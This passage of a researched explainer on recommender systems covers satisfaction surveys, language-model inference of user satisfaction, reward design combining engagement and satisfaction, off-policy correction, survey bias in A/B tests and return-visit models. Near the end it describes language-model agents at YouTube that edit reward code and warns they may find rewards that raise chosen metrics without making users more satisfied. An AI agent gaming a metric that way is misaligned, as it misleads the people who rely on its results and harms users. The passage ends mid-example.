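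Bakhshi and colleagues limit the damage in another way, by keeping middling predictions from affecting the ranking. Their system boosts videos with predictions above 0.76, where 80% of answers were positive, demotes those below 0.38 and leaves the rest alone. A video can still cross the upper threshold because its prediction happens to be too high.

The most direct way to check the model's predictions is to survey users about a random sample of the videos at the top of their feeds. The answers have to be new, because the model has already been fitted to the ones it trained on. If the model predicted 95% satisfaction and 70% of 400 answers are positive, the 25-point gap is far larger than the standard error of 2.3 points. The platform should also show and survey some videos that the model ranked low. Users see the videos it overrates and can report their disappointment, but a video it underrates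 may never be shown and so never get the answers that would correct its score.

### Inferring satisfaction with language models

Most satisfaction models reduce behaviour to numbers, such as seconds spent on a page, but the same number can mean opposite things. In ordinary web search, spending more than 30 seconds on a result usually suggests that the user is satisfied. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is unreliable for AI overviews, the generated summaries that now appear above many search results. A user may spend a long time on a result because the overview did not answer her question, or because it made her curious. A language model that can read the query, the overview and the result may be able to distinguish the two cases.

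The language model infers how satisfied a user was from what they did after seeing an item, so it can estimate survey answers for users who saw the item but were never asked. To rank videos that nobody has seen, a recommender would still need another model that predicts satisfaction in advance. That model could perhaps be trained on the inferred answers, but it would then inherit their errors.

The team, from Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, used two datasets. The first contains 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who rated an overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up survey and gave reasons. The second comes from a laboratory study in which 31 people rated overviews for 554 queries. Each query has about four recorded behaviours, such as looking at the overview, opening a result or rewording the search.

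The method, called STaRS, gives the language model a written description of these behaviours, along with the text of any results the user saw or opened. The model explains what each behaviour suggests, labels it as a sign of satisfaction, a sign of dissatisfaction or neither, and then predicts a score.

The team trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 5,271 of the search engine's queries. They rewarded it for predicting scores close to the user's and for judging individual behaviours correctly. Nobody had labelled the behaviours, so a larger language model supplied the labels. The team used only the explanations that had led it to the user's actual score, and took a majority vote among them. They then kept only the labels for behaviours whose removal changed the predicted score by at least one point.

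On the other 1,318 queries, the trained model's predictions had a correlation of 0.464 with users' ratings. The best conventional models, which received the behaviours as numbers along with a quality score for the overview, reached about 0.41. The trained model's average error was 1.08 points, compared with 1.23 for the conventional model with the smallest error. An error of 1.08 is still large on a five-point scale, where always guessing 3 would never be off by more than two points. The model was also poor at identifying the exact rating. Its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the five ratings, was 0.258, where 1 is perfect.

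Without special training, the larger language model reached a correlation of 0.412 on the same queries. The correlation fell to 0.350 without the behaviours, 0.362 without the overview's text, and 0.358 when the model had to give a score without interpreting each behaviour. Training the smaller model on the final score alone gave 0.411, so the rise to 0.464 came from also rewarding its judgements of individual behaviours.

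The trained model's explanations are less reliable than they sound. Across all 1,318 queries, they included at least one of the user's own reasons in only 50% of cases, though another language model sorted the explanations into categories for this comparison and may have added errors. In one case that did match, a user searched for a conference poster layout, looked at the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. The explanation attributed the long look to the overview being too wordy, and the user had ticked "Too Verbose".

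As in Google's offline test, the results cover only people who answered the survey. Running a language model on every view would also take far more computation than a logistic regression, so the method is better suited to evaluating a system than to scoring thousands of candidates.

The study also tested four automatic measures of whether an overview is faithful to its sources. On the search engine's data, these correlated with satisfaction at only 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.23 to 0.32 for measures of relevance to the query. The correlations may be low because users seldom check the sources, or because most overviews are faithful enough that the differences don't matter. In either case, a model that predicts satisfaction perfectly could still give a high score to an inaccurate overview if it is relevant and pleasant to read.

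## Putting predicted satisfaction into the reward

Predicted satisfaction changes what users see only if the platform puts it into the reward, the number a recommender is trained or tuned to maximise. Platforms usually keep engagement in the reward too, so they need a rule for combining the two. Different rules can rank the same items differently even if every prediction is correct.

### A sum, a product or a threshold

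Suppose a platform predicts how long a user would watch each of three videos and how likely each is to satisfy her.

| | Minutes | Chance of satisfaction | Sum: minutes + 20 × chance | Product: minutes × chance | Product, or zero if the chance is below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.55 | 21.0 | 5.50 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.90 | 24.0 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| C | 8 | 0.78 | 23.6 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| Order | A, C, B | B, C, A | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

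A weighted sum trades satisfaction against viewing time at a fixed rate. With a weight of 20, ten extra percentage points of satisfaction are worth two minutes of viewing, however long the video is. The ranking depends heavily on the weight. A weight of 5 ranks the videos A, C, B, the same as ranking by minutes alone, while 10 gives C, A, B and 12 gives C, B, A. A long viewing time can also make up for almost any amount of dissatisfaction. With a weight of 20, a 40-minute video with a 10% chance of satisfying the user would score 42 and rank first.

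The product would give that video a score of 4 and rank it last. If satisfied and dissatisfied users watch for equally long, the product is the expected number of minutes that satisfied users spend on the video, which resembles YouTube's "valued watchtime". The product has no explicit weight, but the platform could give satisfaction more weight by raising its probability to a power above 1 before multiplying. A power of 1.5 changes the order from C, A, B to C, B, A, and a power of 3 changes it to B, C, A. *DCEO* (2026), which deals with shopping searches, adds up weighted logarithms of the predictions. This gives the same order as raising each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplying the results.

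A threshold gives no reward to videos whose predicted satisfaction falls below it. This rules out A entirely, however long people would watch it. The drawback is that the reward changes abruptly at the threshold. A ten-minute video with a 74% chance of satisfying the user scores nothing, while a one-minute video with a 76% chance scores 0.76.

### Who chooses the weights

The company's staff usually choose the weights, which *ReAlign* (2026) says "encode product-level preferences". According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), a paper on work at Pinterest, many teams set the weights through offline analysis and repeated live experiments, then apply the same weights to every request for long periods.

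Several newer systems automate the search:

- *ACT* (2025) tries a grid of weights, discards those that would break limits set on other metrics, and picks the smallest of the rest. It repeats the search regularly, for example every day.
- *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for weights that improve retention-related metrics while keeping immediate engagement level. Predictions of bad outcomes get negative weights.
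- The Pinterest system chooses weights separately for each request. *SaFRO* (2026) does the same for each search on a short-video service, but keeps every weight within limits so that no single objective dominates.
- *xMTF* (2025) replaces the formula with a learned model, because choosing the right kind of formula is itself difficult.

In each case, people still have to set the limits or choose the outcome that the search optimises. A platform can use data on satisfaction and engagement to measure how much of one it gives up to gain some of the other, but not to decide whether the trade is worth making. If it chooses whichever trade gives the best retention, it has made retention the goal.

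Live tests can also make a poorly chosen weight look good. *DCEO* reports that adding a predicted action to the ranking formula makes that action more common. So if satisfied survey answers rise after a platform gives predicted satisfaction more weight, the rise shows that the prediction works, but it is little evidence about whether the new weight is better for users.

### What "reward shaping" means

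Recommender researchers call this kind of change "reward shaping", a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. In that field, it usually means adding bonuses that help the program learn faster without changing what counts as success.

Carelessly chosen bonuses can change the goal. In a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. It got a bonus for moving towards the target and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

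Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the lecture discusses, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the bonus for moving from s to s′ at

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel:

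[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the run, or the run is long enough for discounting to make the last term negligible, the total added reward depends only on where the run started. That total is the same however the system behaves, so the best behaviour stays the best. A bicycle that circles back loses the reward it gained by approaching the target. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may alter the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all the changes that preserve the best behaviour in a given task.

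A platform that adds satisfaction to its reward wants to change which behaviour is best. In the example, changing the reward from minutes watched to the product changes the best choice from A to C. A potential-based bonus could never do this, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not apply, and the new recommendations will be better only if the new reward measures value more accurately.

In recommender research, the term can also mean estimating the existing reward more accurately. *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for correcting inaccurate estimates of a user's feedback with the feedback of similar users.

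### Recommendation as a series of decisions

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, ECML PKDD 2025) describes how Google put predicted satisfaction into the reward of a large commercial recommender. An earlier version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, appeared at a workshop in 2021 and as a preprint in 2022.

The team treats recommendation as a decision process with four parts. The state s is the user's interests and current context, which the system infers from her history. The action a is the item it recommends. After each action the state changes in a way nobody knows exactly, and the system receives a reward r(s, a). A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of recommending each item in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, which includes rewards from items the user consumes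 later:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

To improve the policy, the team uses an algorithm called REINFORCE. For each recommendation in the logs, it changes the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

Rₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The first factor sets the size of the step, and the second is the direction that makes the recommended item more likely. Suppose a policy uses softmax to turn three items' scores into probabilities, and each item has a probability of one third. If the policy recommends the third item and the total reward is 6, the step is proportional to 6 × (1 − 1/3) = +4 for that item's score and 6 × (−1/3) = −2 for each of the others. A recommended item with a total reward of zero causes no step.

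### Learning from an older recommender's choices

REINFORCE assumes that the policy in training chose the items in the logs. In practice, earlier versions and other recommenders chose them, so items that those systems favoured get more steps than they should. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe how YouTube corrects for this. If β(a|s) is the probability that the older systems would choose the item, they multiply each step by

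π(a|s) / β(a|s)

This is a form of inverse propensity weighting that corrects for selection bias from the older systems' choices. If those systems showed an item four times as often as the new policy would, each showing gets a weight of one quarter.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the bias with ten items whose rewards are 1 to 10. The older system shows worse items more often, with probabilities falling from 10/55 for the worst to 1/55 for the best. Without the correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the logs, so it picks the best item only 4.5% of the time and earns an average reward of 5.5. With the correction, it learns to pick the best item, which earns 10.

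A complete correction would also multiply together the ratios for every later recommendation in the session, and adjust for how often each policy leads users into each state. The resulting weight can be enormous. It reaches 1,024 if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten later choices. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current item, which introduces a small bias but makes the training updates much less noisy. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses ratios from several steps. YouTube also caps each weight at about 20. When the team raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%, perhaps because the policy learned too much from a few lucky recommendations.

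YouTube could not record β directly, because many systems contributed to the logs and some always made the same choice in the same situation. The team therefore trained a second output of the network to predict which item the older systems would choose.

A further adjustment accounts for users seeing many items at once. The ordinary correction trains the policy to put all its probability on the single best item. Chen and colleagues instead use the probability that an item appears at least once in K draws from the policy. This multiplies each training step by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the item's probability in a single draw. For K = 16, an item with a probability of 1% gets a step about 14 times as large, but at 30% the multiplier is only 0.08. Once an item is almost certain to appear, training barely raises its probability further, which leaves room for other items. The method assumes that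 a user engages with at most one item from the set.

In live tests, the basic correction almost tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently recommended videos, and people watched 0.53% more videos, with no significant change in watch time. The adjustment for multiple items then raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains cannot be added together, because each test used the previous version as its baseline.

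Chen and colleagues take the extra videos as a sign of more enjoyment, but the tests measured only engagement.

### Google's imputation head

To justify adding satisfaction to the reward, Christakopoulou and colleagues examined more than two million interactions for which they had survey answers. Users who gave higher ratings had typically completed more of the item, but interactions with similar completion ratios had very different ratings.

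Completion is therefore a poor substitute for asking users. Other behaviour may still be informative, since the team looked only at completion ratios, which depend on an item's length. Some of the spread must also come from people answering surveys inconsistently.

Roughly one interaction in thousands had a survey answer, so the team predicted the missing answers with an "imputation head", a second output on the policy's network. The network summarises the user's history and context as one list of numbers and each item as another. The policy uses these lists to choose items, and the imputation head uses them to predict the chance that the user would rate an item four or five stars. The team then multiplied the engagement reward by a function of this chance.

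Three details of the training matter:

- **Stopped gradient.** Survey answers train only the imputation head's own layers. The team blocks them from changing the shared lists, so a small and unusual set of answers cannot damage what the policy has learned from far more plentiful engagement data.
- **Delayed start.** At first the policy trains on engagement alone. The team adds predicted satisfaction once the imputation head has learned to predict it, because early predictions would be close to random and would reward the wrong items.
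- **Class weights.** Most answers are four or five stars, so a model can do fairly well by predicting that everything is satisfying. Counting each lower rating three or five times gave the best results on answers held back for testing. Much larger weights made both outputs less accurate.

Class weights distort the predictions, as balancing did in Google's response-rate model, so the team calibrates them afterwards. Without calibration, a weight of 5 would turn a true 90% chance of satisfaction into a prediction of 64%, and a 75% threshold would exclude items that satisfy nine users in ten.

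The best combination of inputs was the user's history, the item, its creator and the time the user spent on it. Time spent was the least informative item feature on its own, but it helped considerably when combined with the others.

### Why the threshold beat the plain product

Google tested two ways of using the predicted chance of satisfaction. Multiplying the reward by this chance reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Multiplying by it only when it was above 0.75, and giving no reward otherwise, did considerably better. The paper calls this second method a "hinge" and explains that the policy needed a clearer distinction between highly satisfying items and the rest.

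The three invented videos show how this can happen. Suppose a recommender recommends each video in proportion to its reward, as an uncorrected REINFORCE policy would if the logs contained all three equally often. The last two columns give the average minutes that satisfied and dissatisfied users spend per recommendation.

| Reward | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Satisfied minutes | Dissatisfied minutes |
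|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 42% | 25% | 33% | 5.72 | 2.61 |
| Product | 32% | 32% | 36% | 5.74 | 2.27 |
| Product with threshold | 0% | 46% | 54% | 5.85 | 1.22 |

As in Google's tests, the product reward reduces dissatisfied minutes but barely changes satisfied ones, while the threshold reward improves both. With the product reward, A still gets almost a third of recommendations because its long viewing time makes up for its low chance of satisfaction.

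If the recommender showed only the best video, both rules would choose C. Google's policy corrects for the older systems' choices, so it would favour the best videos more strongly than this example does. But it is a candidate generator, which passes many videos to a separate ranking model. Under the plain product it can still pass on videos like A, and a ranking model that gives weight to long viewing can still put them first. This probably explains part of the threshold's advantage.

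Predicted satisfaction also tends to vary less than engagement. The chances in the example differ by a factor of 1.6 at most, while actual viewing times can range from seconds to an hour. Raising the chance to a power above 1 exaggerates these differences, and Google found that this slightly improved the plain product. Doing the same with the threshold made no significant difference, because the threshold already separates the items sharply.

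The threshold disadvantages items the model is unsure about. In the earlier example of a new video and an established one, shrinkage lowered the new video's predicted satisfaction from 0.85 to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.75, the policy would get no reward for showing the new video, however much users enjoyed it.

A platform could avoid the threshold's sudden drop by subtracting from the reward for each dissatisfied minute, which the plain product counts as zero. If each dissatisfied minute cancels half a satisfied one, A scores 10 × (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.45) = 3.25, B scores 5.10 and C scores 5.36. This ranks them C, B, A, as the threshold does. The paper does not report testing this version, and someone would still have to decide how much to subtract for each dissatisfied minute.

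### Google's live test

Google compared the new reward with one based only on engagement, for over a month and on a fixed set of randomly assigned users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

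These effects are small. If 80 of every 100 minutes had been satisfying before, the change would add about 0.18 satisfying minutes and remove about 0.19 unsatisfying ones. But Google changed only one of several candidate generators and did not change the ranking model, so the test may understate the effect the reward could have across the whole system.

The two engagement measures in the table also rely on predictions. Survey answers are too rare to measure the effect precisely, so Google uses another model to predict how satisfied users were with everything they consumed, and combines its predictions with recorded engagement. Its inputs and design differ from those of the imputation head, which reduces the risk that the policy is exploiting errors in its own reward. But both models predict survey answers, so any bias in the answers could affect both. The team also found that predicting whether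 a user was satisfied worked better than predicting the exact rating, and suggests this may be because the measuring model was trained in a similar way.

The other measures therefore matter. Actual survey answers moved in the same direction, though the paper gives no margins of error for them. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are more independent evidence, because the imputation head used none of them as inputs or labels. Most users rarely press these buttons, but a 3% fall in dismissals is hard to explain as an error shared by two satisfaction models. So the new reward probably made recommendations slightly more satisfying.

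It is less clear that the threshold was in the right place. The paper suggests that users tend to answer surveys about items they found highly satisfying. Class weights help the model learn from rare low ratings, but calibration then brings its predictions back into line with the ratings of the people who answered, so this bias remains. The paper describes no weighting by response rate, although Christakopoulou had led Google's 2020 work on that problem. If satisfied users are three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, a threshold of 75% satisfaction among those who answer corresponds to 50% among all users, as in the earlier sensitivity analysis. Testing different thresholds could compensate if this ratio were the same for every item. If it varies, the threshold will let through some items that most users dislike and exclude others that most users like.

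### Newer designs

Developers of recent systems have tried to make predicted satisfaction easier to add to the reward or keep up to date. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) ranks titles with a large language model. Its developers worried that training on raw viewing records would favour binge-watching over discovery, and immediate clicks over long-term retention. They therefore use separate reward models to score each past interaction, and the score determines how much that interaction counts in training. They describe this as easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

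If the training loss is the usual negative log-probability of the chosen title, weighting it by the reward gives the same step as REINFORCE without the off-policy correction. The simpler method would then have the weakness shown in the ten-item example, where titles keep an unwarranted advantage if an earlier recommender showed them often.

Li and colleagues at Kuaishou object that reward shaping usually depends on a satisfaction model trained offline, which can't adapt quickly to new survey answers. This applies less to Google's system, which retrained continuously on data less than a day old. Their alternative leaves satisfaction out of the reward and relies on the loss that pushes the main ranking towards the order in the survey answers. They adapted this loss from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models:

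loss = −log σ(β × [log(m⁺/m⁻) − log(q⁺/q⁻)])

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the main model's scores for the better and worse video, q⁺ and q⁻ are the scores from the small network that learns from survey answers, and σ is the same function as in that network's own loss. The team set the constant β to 0.1. The loss falls as the main model separates the two videos more sharply than the survey network does. With β this small, the survey network has little influence on the strength of the push. If the survey network favours the better video by 4 to 1 and the main model favours it by 2 to 1, the push is only about 7% stronger than if the two ratios were reversed.

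This method scored 0.373 in an offline test, compared with 0.348 for the team's own version of Google's imputation head. It doesn't explicitly weight satisfaction against watch time, but the team still has to decide how much the survey losses count in training, which has much the same effect.

YouTube has gone further and let language models write the reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that proposes changes and another that picks the most promising for live tests. The first agent analyses user logs, looks for signals that might predict long-term satisfaction and edits the code that defines the reward. It has about a hundred signals and combinations to consider, including watch time, survey answers and retention.

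Rewards are hard to compare offline. A model trained to predict clicks will usually have a lower error than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The agent therefore scores each new reward by how well the resulting model's predictions match another sign of success, such as whether users watch for a long time.

In one case the existing reward had the form (A + B) × C, where A, B and C are undisclosed signals. The agent multiplied it by a new factor reflecting whether the user is actively engaging with the site. In a live test, this raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.13% to 0.22%) and a metric for YouTube as a whole by 0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%). Adjusting four numbers in the reward brought similar gains within two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without improving both metrics.

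The agents can run about a hundred experiments a week, while engineers working by hand can run about ten at most. Picking the best of so many results tends to exaggerate the gain, for the same reason that top-ranked videos disappoint, so a fresh test of each winning reward would give a better estimate. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction, but they don't name the metrics that improved, and the offline score they give as an example measures long viewing. Agents that search this efficiently will also be efficient at finding rewards that raise the chosen metrics without making users more satisfied.

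## Testing the result with live experiments and return visits

A platform that can try a hundred rewards a week needs to distinguish those that serve users better from those that only score well. The standard test is a randomised experiment, or A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new reward. The test works for anything the platform records for every user, such as minutes watched, but it can fail for survey answers, because users choose whether to respond and the new reward can affect that choice.

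### When a survey misleads in a randomised experiment

Suppose a platform surveys 100,000 users under the old reward and 100,000 under the new one, and 60% of each group are satisfied. Satisfied users answer 3% of surveys in both groups. Dissatisfied users answer 2% under the old reward but only 1% under the new one, perhaps because the new feed makes them close the app before the survey appears.

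| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from 60,000 satisfied users | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Answers from 40,000 dissatisfied users | 800 | 400 |
| Share of answers that are satisfied | 69% | 82% |

The survey shows a gain of 13 percentage points although nobody is more satisfied. The gain is about ten times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant, and sending more surveys would make the false result look even more certain.

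As with the ranking of items, the bias would not change which group comes out ahead if the ratio of satisfied users' response rate to dissatisfied users' response rate were the same in both groups. In the example, that ratio rises from 1.5 to 3. Much smaller changes matter too, because the real effects are small. If 75% of answers report satisfaction, a 2% rise in the ratio increases that share by about 0.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 0.5%. Google and Kuaishou each reported a gain of about that size in their live tests.

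Comparing response rates gives some warning. In the example, 2.6% of users answer under the old reward and 2.2% under the new one, and chance can't explain a difference that large. But equal response rates don't rule out the problem, as a second invented example shows:

| | Users in each group | Satisfied, in both groups | Answers, old reward | Answers, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 50,000 | 80% | 1,500 | 2,000 |
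| Occasional users | 50,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 500 |

Each group returns 2,500 answers, but 64% of the answers are positive under the old reward and 72% under the new one. The true satisfaction rate is 60% in both groups.

### Correcting the comparison

Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) studied this problem at Google in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* and distinguished two effects that a platform might want to know.

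One is the average effect on everyone in the experiment. Because the platform assigned users at random, it can treat each group as a separate missing-data problem, estimate average satisfaction in each and subtract. One way to do this is outcome regression, which trains a model on the people who answered and uses it to predict satisfaction for everyone in their group. In the second example, the model would predict 80% for frequent users and 40% for occasional ones. Averaged over all 100,000 users, these predictions come to 60% in both groups, so the estimated effect is zero.

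The other is the effect on people who got the new reward and answered the survey. The platform knows how satisfied they are, so it only has to estimate how satisfied they would have been under the old reward. A model trained on the old group's answers would predict 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, which matches what the new group's respondents reported, so the effect is again zero. This approach doesn't require estimating the satisfaction of people who didn't answer. But unlike engagement metrics, which cover everyone, the result describes only the few who did.

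Both estimates assume that recorded facts, such as how often someone visits, explain the link between answering and satisfaction. In the first example, whether people answer depends directly on how satisfied they are, so neither estimate would remove the false gain.

Yildiz and colleagues compared several estimators in 5,000 simulated experiments with 10,000 users each. The treatment had no effect on satisfaction, but it raised the response rate from 9% to 15% and changed who answered, so a plain comparison of the answers showed a gain of about 7 percentage points. Two variables determined both satisfaction and the chance of answering. The analyst could see these variables in half of the tests and only distorted versions of them in the other half. The table gives the median size of the error in percentage points.

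| Method | Everyone, true variables | Everyone, distorted variables | Respondents, true variables | Respondents, distorted variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.8 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Outcome regression | 6.1 | 10 | 7.8 | 12 |
| Doubly robust | 6.1 | 9.6 | – | – |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Regression with control variables | – | – | 1.9 | 2.8 |
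| Entropy balancing | – | – | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The doubly robust method combines outcome regression with weighting, and in theory works if either the outcome model or the weighting model is correct. The two balancing methods weight one group of people to resemble another. Entropy balancing matches the groups' averages on the recorded variables, while adversarial balancing adjusts the weights until a classifier can hardly distinguish the groups.

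An ordinary regression that controlled for the recorded variables estimated the effect on respondents almost as well as the best method. Inverse weighting had a similar median error, but when the variables were distorted, a few extreme estimates put its average off by 33 points.

Adversarial balancing had the smallest errors in estimating the effect on everyone, but the best method probably depends on the size of the experiment. With the true variables, outcome regression was wrong by less than 0.1 points on average, and its errors in single experiments came almost entirely from having few answers. An experiment with a hundred times as many users would cut that noise to roughly a tenth. Adversarial balancing had an average error of 2.8 points, which more users might not reduce.

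No method was close to precise enough to detect a gain of half a percent. The simulations also gave every method favourable conditions, because the two variables fully explained the link between satisfaction and answering.

### Keeping the metric separate from the reward

A platform with too few survey answers can measure satisfaction with a second model, as Google did. But such predictions can be weak. At a workshop reported on by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual survey answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers. If this metric makes the same errors as the reward the system is optimised for, those errors will show up as improvements.

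In the earlier example of 100 equally good videos, the top video's predicted satisfaction averaged 95%, although its true rate was 70%. Suppose the platform now evaluates that video with a metric that makes errors of the same typical size:

| Correlation between the errors of metric and reward | Satisfaction reported for the top video |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same model) | 95% |
| 0.5 | about 83% |
| 0 | 70% (the truth) |

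The reward model and the model used as a metric can share errors because they learned from the same survey answers, use the same inputs, or rely on the same estimate of who responds, as at TikTok. To reduce these shared errors, a platform can reserve a random set of users whose answers never train the reward, and build the metric from those answers with different inputs. This doesn't correct faults in the survey question. If people overstate how much they enjoy documentaries, they will do so in both sets of answers, so the platform also needs other kinds of evidence, such as complaints or return visits.

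Even complaints may not be an independent measure of success. The model that Bakhshi and colleagues built at Meta takes signs of negative feedback as inputs, and their live test counted a fall in negative feedback as a success. A ranking that demotes posts likely to draw complaints should reduce complaints whether or not the survey answers improved it. Meta could measure what the survey added by comparing the system with one that has the same inputs but no survey answers.

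### What long-running holdouts add

Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms as having several layers of objectives. The ranking formula maximises predictions, and teams decide whether to launch a change after an experiment typically lasting one or two weeks. A team may then compare its users over six to twelve months with a holdout, a random group that has received none of the new features.

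A holdout leaves time for slow effects to appear. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout's. When Facebook removed quality terms, activity rose for a month but was lower after two years. A two-week test would have shown a loss for YouTube's change and a gain for Facebook's.

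Holdouts also correct the overestimate that comes from launching only the changes that tested well. Suppose a team launches ten changes because each appeared to raise satisfaction by 0.3%. Luck inflated some of those results, so the combined effect may be 1.5% rather than 3%. Comparing users who have all ten changes with the holdout would show the combined effect, but not which changes worked.

Long experiments bring back a form of selection bias, because users leave. Suppose 60 of every 100 users are satisfied in both groups, and the new reward drives away 20 of the 40 dissatisfied users in its group. Of the 80 who remain, 75% are satisfied, which looks like an improvement. The platform has to count everyone it originally assigned, including people who no longer open the app. It can't easily survey those people, but it can record that they left.

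### Return visits as a sign of value

Return visits are an appealing check because the platform observes them for every user without a survey, and because returning is a fairly deliberate act.

Return visits in ordinary logs are open to confounding. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes work at Pinterest that treats going back to saved content as an arguable sign of satisfaction. Users who went back sooner were active on more days in the following month. But the paper acknowledges that more active users may come back sooner whatever they think of what they saved. A randomised experiment removes this confounding.

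To include return visits in a recommender's reward, a platform has to work out which of the many items a user saw brought them back. Researchers have tried asking users directly, modelling the timing of their visits, and predicting later visits from early behaviour.

### Asking users whether they will return

Meta's Retentive Relevance survey asks users how likely they are to return for more of the same. Bakhshi and colleagues based it on a psychological theory that intentions strongly predict behaviour. They first interviewed eight people to check that the question was clear. The interviewees could usually tell it apart from questions about whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests. In the full survey, answers to the new question correlated with answers to those two questions at 0.63 and 0.58, when each user's answers were averaged within a type of content.

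The main test was whether a user's answer helped predict if they would come back and watch recommended videos the next day. The baseline model already used 28 days of engagement, same-day activity, the user's age group and facts about the content. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Inputs | All users | Users with little recorded engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With Retentive Relevance | 0.860 | 0.700 |
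| With "worth your time" | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With interest matching | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only Retentive Relevance made a statistically significant difference. Among users with little recorded engagement, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

It is less clear whether the answers reveal anything about the post. Someone who opens the app every morning will probably say she is likely to return, whichever video she has just watched. The 28 days of history account for much of this habit among regular users, but little of it among users with a short record, for whom the answers helped most. The survey may therefore work partly because new users' answers reflect how often they plan to use the app. To check, Meta could show similar users different posts at random and see whether the posts with better answers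 bring more people back.

Answers to the "worth your time" question did not help predict whether people returned the next day. They should have helped at least slightly if people returned because the previous day's videos had been worth watching. Perhaps one video is too small a part of a day to matter, or next-day returns may depend mostly on things other than whether the time was well spent.

Meta also ran a 14-day live test of the ranking that uses predicted answers:

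| Measure | Change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% ± 1.3 |

The paper labels these figures both as percentages and as percentage points, but only percentages make sense for sessions per user. The rise in sessions amounts to three extra visits in every 10,000, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. The reductions in complaints are much larger, so the system clearly reduced what users disliked but hardly changed how often they came back.

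In a 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the survey as a way to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the version published in 2026, they claim only that the survey helps predict whether users return in the short term, and they say the results do not establish longer-run value to users.

### Inferring value from the timing of visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to learn what users value without asking them. It builds on the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which session length can't distinguish content that the reflective self (system 2) values from moreish content that appeals to the impulsive self (system 1). The paper adds the assumption that both kinds of content bring people back, but the pull of moreish content fades faster.

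They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also use for aftershocks, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. A user's rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over her past visits, at times t′. The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier visit caused. Each past visit is expected to directly trigger α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the value effect fades at the slower rate β₂.

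Suppose time is in days, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. A moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a valuable session has the two numbers reversed. Each triggers half a visit on average, so counting return visits would not tell them apart. Their timing does:

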